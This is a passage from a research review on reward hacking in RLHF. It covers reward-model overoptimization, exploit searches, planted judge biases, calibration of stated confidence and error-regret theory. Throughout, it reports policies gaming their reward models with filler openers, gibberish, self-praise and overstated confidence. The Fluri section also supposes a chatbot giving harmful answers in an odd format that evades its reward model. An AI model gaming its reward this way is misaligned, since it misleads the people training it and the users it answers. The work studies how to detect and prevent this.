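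*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into a single reward model. To score a response, the model multiplies the strength of each of 1,024 factors by that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses, and adds up the results. Strengths and weights can't be negative, and the model learns a probability distribution for each instead of a fixed value. Training favours small values, so a factor that doesn't reliably predict preferences can end up with a weight near zero. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

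Accuracy on those questions rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%, which is still worse than guessing. Removing most of the correlation with length evidently didn't enable the reward model to identify the better answer.

Duan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B against a larger version of their reward model. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and, on average, preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the original's in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not that an ordinary reward model would have done worse. Better evidence comes from a test in which the reward models picked the best of many responses. As selection became stronger, the ordinary reward model's choices showed reward hacking, while the new model's scores stayed in line with those of a gold reward model. But the algorithm doesn't lower uncertain scores, so the gain may come more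 from having few active factors than from the uncertainty estimates.

### Confidence in the policy's answers

A policy can also state how confident it is, for example by ending an answer with "Confidence: 9". This stated confidence is different from the reward model's confidence about which answer people prefer. A perfectly calibrated reward model could still teach a policy to overstate its certainty if people prefer confident answers.

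In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to such statements by adding a random confidence rating, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, to responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in their rating, the reward model ArmoRM favoured the high rating for 97% of good responses and 87% of bad ones. Without any ratings, it preferred the worse response in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse response had a high rating and the better one a low rating.

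The first of two corrections, PPO-M, calibrates the reward model offline by fine-tuning it on pairs of identical responses with different ratings. The high rating is preferred if the response is good, and the low rating if it is bad. This training reduced the share of bad responses on which another reward model favoured the high rating from 94% to 38%. The model's accuracy on responses without ratings hardly changed.

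The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during policy training. It removes the confidence rating, scores the answer by itself and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The reward is then

score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 with 0.1. For an answer that scores 0, the same ratings earn −0.8 and 0.8, so admitting doubt pays. An above-average score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however, so the policy may still learn to be confident about mistakes that the reward model likes.

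Leng and colleagues measured calibration error on the policies' own answers, comparing stated confidence with how often the answers were correct. They compared PPO-M and PPO-C with ordinary PPO in 24 settings, covering two language models, two prompt styles and six question sets. The error was lower than with ordinary PPO in 23 settings for PPO-M and in all 24 for PPO-C. For example, when Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the error was 25.7 points with ordinary PPO, 19.1 with PPO-M and 15.5 with PPO-C. Scores on two tests of general chat ability changed little.

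The policies became less overconfident, but they didn't consistently get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. PPO-M improved AUC in only 13 of the 24 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. Much of the fall in calibration error could therefore come from stating lower confidence in general, which reduces the error whenever a policy is overconfident but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Stated confidence can also get worse when developers correct something else, such as the length of answers.

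## Is a better reward model exploited less during online learning?

A better reward model is usually exploited less. Policies trained on one generally reach a higher true reward and take longer to find an exploit, but many still find one if training continues. Researchers can only detect this by training a policy on the reward model and tracking the true reward. Tests like Crome's, in which a reward model picks the best of 32 finished responses, can't show it.

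### Reward models fixed before the agent trains

The earliest evidence comes from games. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, as the agent improved. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons when the agent had barely started to learn. The labels came from the game's score, so they contained no human error.

The agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which each side scores when the other misses, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless volleys of the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably showed plenty of missed balls and hardly any winning shots.

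A reward model might do better if its data also included skilled play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained agents and reward models together, using expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons, 6,300 of them from play during training. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

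The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though starting with a finished reward model might have helped it learn faster. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

In most of the nine games, these reward models had matched the true score reasonably well on the play of the agent they were trained with. During joint training, new labels could close a loophole as soon as the agent began to use it often. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in the true score during this training, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

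A successful policy is weak evidence that the reward model trained alongside it will work for another policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied relearning failures, in which a new policy trained on an already learned reward model performs badly. It used simulated control tasks and environments small enough to list every state. How severe the failures were could depend on the reward model's design and on which recordings of behaviour it was trained on. The paper recommends that researchers test learned rewards by training new policies on them. Training a policy on a reward model fixed offline is always a test of this kind, because no policy was trained alongside the reward model.

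### How far a policy can go

The game experiments show that frozen reward models can fail, but not how much a better one would help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models. They replaced human labellers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

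They defined the distance between the optimised policy and the reference policy as

d = √KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

For a policy that generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance, which is the square root of the KL divergence, is 1.35 for the best of 16 responses and 2.43 for the best of 1,000. With reinforcement learning, the distance grows throughout training.

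In both cases the true reward first rose with distance and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best of n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Gao and colleagues set the true reward of the starting policy to zero and fitted a and b separately for each method. The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy overtake it. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

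A small improvement in b can make a large difference. The following values are invented for illustration, and both reward models have a = 0.5.

| Distance d | True reward with b = 0.20 | True reward with b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 20 | −1.98 | 1.01 |
| 30 | −5.41 | −0.31 |

The better reward model raises the peak from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves it from distance 4.5 to distance 10.3, but a policy trained far enough still ends up worse than when it started.

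Larger reward models produced this kind of improvement. With reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit reward models of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as size increased. More data also raised the true reward and reduced hacking, but less regularly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit scaling law for the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the true reward, whereas training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

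There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstood optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If that held generally, developers could judge a reward model's robustness offline from its held-out loss. But these reward models had the same architecture and were trained on pairs from the same source. Reward models that differ in those respects could have the same loss but quite different weaknesses.

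Gao and colleagues attribute the limited gain and later fall in true reward to different kinds of error. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise with a third of the true reward's variance, then under their assumptions about how the true reward and noise are distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of true reward on average. This noise reduces the gain in true reward but never makes it fall. They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

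The KL penalty did not raise the true reward at any given distance. It made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from optimisation but reached its peak true reward at almost the same distance.

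Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n selection using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the true reward for up to 60,000. The curves may describe human preferences less well, because the gold model may share some errors with the proxies. An exploit that both models score too highly would not appear as a fall in the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that researchers later found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model.

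### Searching for exploits before training

If unfamiliar responses cause the fall, developers can look for them before the policy does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues train a separate policy to find responses that a reward model overrates. The search compares the score from the reward model under attack, r₁, with the score from a second reward model, r₂. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is above the average for the reference policy's answers to that prompt, the searching policy receives

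r₁ − λ × r₂,

where λ is between 8 and 12.

Suppose λ is 10. A response with scores of 1 and −2 gets 21 points, while one with scores of 3 and 2 gets −17. The search therefore favours responses that the first model rates above average and the second rates very badly. When the researchers gave both scores equal weight, the search's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

They attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench and found a different weakness in each. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B gave high scores to some long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to some responses without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the overrated response was worse in 100% of cases for the Skywork model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B.

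These exploits become training data without new human labels. In each new pair, the chosen response is an ordinary one from the reference policy and the rejected response is an exploit. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then searched for exploits of the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, though the reward model may still have had weaknesses that this method couldn't find.

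Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with the resulting reward model. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with RRM or two kinds of ensemble. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, the best true reward improved only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay reward hacking.

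The gain would have been easy to miss offline, since accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Few RewardBench pairs contain responses as strange as the exploits. The measurements of the policy also have a weakness, because they came from AI judges and another reward model. One of the judges, Llama 405B, agreed that Llama-Nemotron's exploits were worse in only 24% of cases, compared with 83% for people, so it could have missed some of the hacking.

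Like an ensemble, the search misses errors that its reward models share. Disagreement was also a good guide to quality only when it was large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among the exploits but −0.05 among ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues infer that subtracting a penalty for disagreement during policy training, as some ensemble methods do, may mostly add noise. Disagreement can still help find bad examples beforehand.

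Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the policy worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

### Which biases a policy finds

A search may turn up errors that an ordinary policy would never exploit. To study which errors matter, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a language model that judged responses against a rubric. The policy trained on

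clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a response has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was the use of certain words, a blessing, praise of the response itself or a particular format. With two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, this made eight runs.

The clean judge has its own biases, so its score is only a substitute for the true reward. But the bonus measures exactly how much the policy gains from the planted bias. Wang and colleagues marked the start of hacking as the step when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

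The policy, Qwen3 4B, exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares successful and unsuccessful responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among successful responses than among unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
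| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with success, though six runs can't establish this as a general rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also makes these features more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often.

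In the other two runs, which rewarded blessings in the instruction task and a particular format in the health task, the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues think it produced these features too rarely to learn that they earned a bonus, and would have needed much longer training to do so. Their hypothesis agrees with the earlier arithmetic for an overrated response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times. If they are right, a bias that was harmless in one run could still cause harm in a longer run, or with a policy that produces the feature more often.

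They also varied the weight of the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. A heavier bonus made hacking start earlier but didn't change which biases the policy found first. A correction that only shrinks a bias may therefore delay hacking without preventing it.

The study also shows how much removing a single bias from the judge can improve a policy. On a separate benchmark, the instruction-following policy scored 33.3 after training with the clean judge alone, but only between 23.7 and 27.3 when it had exploited a planted bias. On the health benchmark, the policy trained with the clean judge scored 47.4, and those that had exploited a bias scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Two of these health policies still finished above the starting score of 42.8, so a developer who compared only their starting and final scores would have seen an improvement.

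### Retraining on the exploits of an earlier run

Outside such experiments, developers don't know a reward model's biases in advance. They can let a policy expose these biases, as Baldo and colleagues did, then penalise the bad behaviours that emerge or use them to retrain the reward model.

A second experiment trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. Its reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. The MindEval benchmark measured quality separately, using simulated conversations rated from 1 to 6. In both this and the earlier short-story experiment, the policy was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that produced 512 responses at each of 200 steps.

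| Training reward | Counselling, best score | Counselling, final score | Stories, best score | Stories, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the counselling policy hacked the reward, as the story-writing policy had. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay". The policy also picked up more substantial faults, such as asking several questions at once and lecturing patients on how a technique works. In the story experiment, some habits spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

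The evolving penalties target such habits as they appear. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their reward scores, and can propose a penalty for a flaw that the reward model seems to favour. A second language model checks every response against the current list, and the policy trains on

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty is removed from the list once the policy stops triggering it. The "Okay" habit grew as fast as before until a penalty for it took effect. The final counselling policy trained without penalties triggered more than four of the listed criteria per reply, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with them.

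The penalties raised both the best and the final scores, although quality still fell slightly from its peak in both experiments. The language model that wrote the penalties was also the benchmark's judge, which might have favoured the penalised policy. To check, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations, and both also rated the penalised policy higher.

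They also trained the counselling policy on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies. Quality again rose and then fell when the policy trained on the reward model alone, even though a reward model given the whole conversation might penalize a repeated habit.

Finally, they tested whether they could use the discovered habits to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from responses produced in the earlier training. In each pair, the rejected response triggered at least one penalty, while the chosen response to the same prompt triggered none and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

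The new reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, versus 78.48% for the original. When a new policy trained on it for the same task, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. This policy's habits mostly differed from those found with the original reward model.

That difference suggests that retraining suppressed many of the targeted habits. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases, so developers also need to look for new exploits during training. Their result is good evidence that one substantial repair can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that repair can't work.

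One reason is that they chose the preferred responses from the top quarter of the original reward model's scores. Suppose that model also overrated warm reassurance, but no penalty covered it. The chosen responses would then tend to contain too much reassurance, and the new pairs would present them as the better answers. The added data could have passed on biases that nobody had listed. Asking psychologists to choose the preferred responses might have given a different result.

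The test also covered only counselling and a single round of retraining. The conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. Retraining could still be useful despite a fall within 200 steps if it made the fall later or smaller.

### Training length and the choice of added data

Bukharin et al. and Baldo et al. both added exploits as rejected examples. The first result looks like a success and the second like a failure, partly because the two papers judged the outcome differently. Bukharin et al. counted their adversarially trained reward model as a success because it supported two to three times as many useful steps, while Baldo et al. counted their retrained counselling model as a failure because quality eventually fell. A reward model could easily support more useful steps, and quality could still eventually fall.

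*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the length of training matters. The researchers used feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then trained new policies on them in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. The new policies were close to optimal in all three. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training lasted substantially longer than it had during the repair. Since the reward function and the task were the same, the extra training is the obvious explanation. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

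The choice of data matters as well. Christiano and colleagues gave their agents similar numbers of labels either early in training or throughout it, but only the later labels covered what the agent did as it improved. The adversarial search had a similar advantage over the counselling experiment because its second round looked for weaknesses in the corrected reward model, whereas all of the added counselling pairs came from policies trained on the original one. Those pairs covered the earlier policies' behaviour well, but the next policy mostly behaved in other ways.

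But close resemblance can't be the whole explanation. The adversarial exploits included gibberish and text without punctuation, while policies that trained too long on an ordinary reward model often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The extreme examples evidently helped anyway, perhaps by lowering the scores of unusual text. The two studies also used different tasks, policies and preference data, and neither varied both the length of training and the source of the added pairs, so we can't tell how much each of these two factors contributed.

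## Why can low offline error still produce a bad policy?

A reward model's offline error is an average over the responses in its test data, so a serious mistake about a rare response hardly changes it. Optimisation moves the policy towards the responses that score highest, so if the model overrates a rare response, that response can become common. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still produce a bad policy, because training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

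### One mistake in 10,000 responses

In an invented example, every ordinary response to a prompt is worth 0, and the reward model correctly scores it 0. One other response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy. Its true value is −5, but the reward model scores it +5. The average error over the reference policy's responses is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 points.

The mistake would also be hard to detect in a test on preference pairs. If developers draw both responses in each pair from the reference policy, only about one pair in 5,000 contains the bad response. The rest are ties, on which even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.693. The mistake raises the average loss to only 0.694.

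The formula for the best policy shows what optimisation does with this reward model.

| KL penalty | How often the best policy gives the bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −5 |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | −3.4 |
| β = 1 | 1.5% | −0.07 |

At β = 0.5, the score of 5 multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(5 / 0.5), or about 22,000, which outweighs its rarity. At β = 1, it multiplies the odds by only 148. But at that β, a score of 9.2 would make the bad response half of all answers, yet raise the average error only from 0.001 to 0.0014.

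A response with a small reference probability p takes up half the policy's answers when it scores about β × log(1/p) above the rest. Rarity therefore gives little protection against a bad response that the reward model overrates. If the response's reference probability fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001, its contribution to the average error would be 100 times smaller, but at β = 0.5 the score margin it needs would rise only from 4.6 to 6.9.

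A second reward model correctly scores the bad response −5 but is wrong by half a point, up or down, on every other response. Its average error is 0.5, about 500 times larger than the first model's. Its policy still loses almost no reward, because the ordinary responses are all equally good and the policy practically never gives the bad one.

When curating data, covering rare responses that the reward model scores highly therefore matters more than improving average accuracy. One well-labelled pair containing the bad response could help more than thousands that refine the scores of ordinary ones. But developers don't know in advance which response to look for, and if they collect 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, there is about an 82% chance that none contains it.

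### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this problem error-regret mismatch and ask which data rule it out. Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best available policy, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They measure a reward model's error as its average absolute error over the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. In the example, that is 0.001 / 5 = 0.0002.

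A data distribution is safe, for a chosen error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. Because this is a worst-case standard, a single reward model within that error limit makes the distribution unsafe if its policy has regret of L or more, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

The first result is that for any task, any L above zero and any data distribution that gives every action in every situation some probability, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. An error of size e on behaviour that makes up a share p of the data adds p × e to the average error, so as the average approaches zero, every individual score approaches the true one. Eventually, the same policies are best under both the learned and the true reward.

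In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a value of ε that is always small enough:

ε < (1 − γ) / √2 × (range of policy returns / range of rewards) × p_min × L.

The discount rate γ sets how much less later rewards count, and a policy's return is its total discounted reward. p_min is the probability of the rarest action in the data. The bound can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2. For one choice repeated forever, it reduces to p_min × L / √2. With p_min at 1 in 10,000 and L at 0.5, the bound is about 0.000035, well below the example's error of 0.0002.

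The problem is much worse for real language models. If each word of a 100-word answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. No developer could train or test a reward model to the precision the bound would then require.

The second result is that, for a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than a share ε of the data. A reward model can then give that policy's behaviour the highest score and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays below ε because so little of the data contains the behaviour, but optimising it produces the bad policy.

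Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but the training data contain almost no harmful answers written with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could score such answers highly with hardly any increase in its training error, and the policy could then learn to give them.

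More varied data can't always solve this problem. Suppose there are at least 1/ε policies with high regret and no behaviour in common. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so in any data distribution at least one of them has a share of ε or less, which makes that distribution unsafe. With ε = 0.001, a thousand harmful styles of answer would be enough. Fluri thinks this condition is not that uncommon, because harmful answers can come in many languages and formats. The remaining option is to make ε smaller, which requires the impractical precision described in the first result.

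The same pattern holds with a KL penalty, though the details differ. If the data cover everything, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best one under the penalty. Under the true reward, a policy that scores higher than the reference policy after the penalty is subtracted must also have a higher reward before it is subtracted, and a reward model close enough to the truth preserves that advantage.

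However, for any fixed error and any finite penalty weight, a distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to the behaviour of a worst-possible policy. The threshold depends on the task and the penalty. A high enough score outweighs any finite penalty, as a score of 9.2 did at β = 1.

A separate theorem covers RLHF itself, with Bradley-Terry training, a KL penalty and responses drawn from the reference policy. These data are unsafe if the reference policy gives every response some probability and every prompt has at least one response that is both bad enough and unlikely enough. Bad enough means a true reward below

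(1 − L) × best reward + L × worst reward.

In the example, this threshold is −2.5 when L = 0.5, and the bad response is worth −5. Language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the condition probably holds for most prompts.

For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also derive a set of linear inequalities that test exactly whether a distribution is safe. Because they are linear, a mixture of two safe distributions is also safe. But calculating the inequalities requires the true reward and a list of the policies with high regret. Developers who had those wouldn't need a reward model, so the test is useful only for theory and toy problems.

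### Does training find the mistake?

The theorems assume that training reaches the best policy for the learned reward, and they don't estimate how often reward models contain this kind of mistake. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and calls the results only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a reason to expect fewer failures in practice. They study a simplified policy that turns a number for each response, called a logit, into a probability. If responses share no features, training without a KL penalty changes a response's logit at the rate

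probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

A rare response therefore gains probability very slowly, even if its score is high and the calculation includes every possible response instead of a sample. At first, its probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability. A response that starts 100 times rarer thus takes about 100 times as long to become common, although the score it needs to be common in the final optimum is only a little higher.

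Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either for a limited time produces nearly the same policy. For the guarantee to hold in longer runs, those responses must be much less probable. When the vectors that represent responses have length 1, each extra unit of training time divides the maximum permitted probability by about 22,000.

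This doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues, because their theorems describe the policy that training moves toward, while Shang and colleagues describe how long training takes to reach it. The delay also fits Wang, Hao and colleagues' explanation of why their policy never exploited two planted biases.

### What preference data leave undetermined

A reward model can also be wrong about responses that its data contain no information about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, so the data identify the reward only partially.

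Different reward functions can fit the offline data equally well, and whether their differences matter depends on how developers use the reward. For example, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the best policy. But kinds of response missing from the data do matter, because any score for them fits the data equally well. Features that always occur together, like length and quality in the RRM example, also matter.

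*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a practical case of this. The researchers compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%. The researchers then used each model to train the same policy, Qwen3 8B, under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

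A reward model can choose the better reply for a bad reason. In one illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply has bullet points. A rule that rewards bullet points and one that rewards sympathy would both favor that reply, but they would train a policy to behave differently. Among its correct choices on RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound written reasons 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The gaps on the other two benchmarks were about as large or larger.

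The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a single comparison between two reward models. The language model Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the others matched them. In addition, the reasons a language model writes may not be what determined its choice.

Accuracy tests discard even more information than preference data do, because they check only the order of two scores. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. Two reward models can both be perfectly accurate and still have different best policies at β = 0.5.

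| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Policy's share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Second reward model | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

No single change of scale would turn one set of scores into the other. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two reward models, but repeated votes on A and B could, since the first model predicts that 73% of people prefer A and the second predicts only 52%.

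### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The gaps between scores also affect how quickly a policy learns. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. A reward model might rank a policy's usual answers correctly but score them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and give low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. This model could have perfect ranking accuracy and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

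They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that, in this setting, training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good response far above everything else.

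The researchers tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five proxy rewards on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth reward kept the true ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale, so the variance reflects how well each reward separates this policy's responses.

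| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of them designed to be slow, so the negative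 correlation isn't evidence that accuracy is harmful.

Reward model accuracy still mattered in longer training. Policies trained on proxy reward models stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and their true reward could eventually fall. Reward models that were accurate on the existing dataset but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. This is a reason to include the policy's own responses when curating data.

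Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because different policies produce different responses. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for one starting policy and worse for a different one. In their experiments with four public reward models, the best choice also varied between language models. The least accurate of the four on RewardBench produced the highest variance and the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but not the largest rise in true reward.

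Some reward-model errors can speed up learning. In one case that Shang and colleagues simulate, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30%. By the formula for logits, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best response's, because the policy gives the mediocre response much more often. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

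A similar effect appeared when Qwen3 1.7B was trained to meet two constraints in each response. With half a point for each constraint, the model sometimes learned to meet only the easier one, while it could learn to meet both when only complete success was rewarded. In other cases the half points worked and the stricter reward failed, so stricter scoring isn't a general remedy.

### Can a benchmark predict the trained policy?

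Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict performance well in best-of-n selection. They used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. Accuracy should matter most for this use, because the choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

Prediction was much weaker for full training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy from Tulu 3, an open family of language models, with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two result columns below come from different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable.

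| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with training prompts like the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with prompts from other data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu that scored poorly | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

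The benchmark identified the worst reward models, which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Among the first nine, a gap of almost 19 benchmark points made hardly any difference to the policy. The three models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

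Tulu and Llama Instruct start from the same base model, so different later training alone was enough to create a mismatch. Changing the KL weight didn't remove the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

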